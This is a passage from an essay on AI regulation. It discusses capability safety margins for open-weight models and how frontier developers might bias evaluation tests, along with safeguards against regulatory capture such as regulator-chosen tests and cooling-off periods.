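The main change would be a safety margin for open weights. Testers would improve the model as much as they could with fine-tuning and extra tools, then classify it as if it were somewhat more capable than their tests showed. Some developers already add such margins when they assess their own models. A margin would delay some harmless releases, and nobody knows how large it should be. A regulator could start with a wide margin for biological weapons and a narrower one for hacking, then adjust both after comparing test results with what users later managed to do.

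### Large developers could shape the tests

The frontier company knows more about testing than the regulator does, so officials will want its help. It may propose tests that its own models pass easily or that favour closed models. For example, a test might check whether a developer monitors its users instead of whether an attacker can get dangerous help. The developer of an open-weight model would fail that test even if the model were harmless.

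Schuett and colleagues advise leaving more of the detail to regulators when industry dominates a standards body. Under a revised scheme, companies could propose tests, but the regulator would choose them and publish its reasons. Anderljung and colleagues list other protections, such as consulting a wide range of interest groups, rotating officials between roles, and making them wait before taking industry jobs. The waiting period would worsen the shortage of testers, because many people who can test frontier models would expect to work for a developer later. The regulator might have to pay closer to industry salaries to recruit them.
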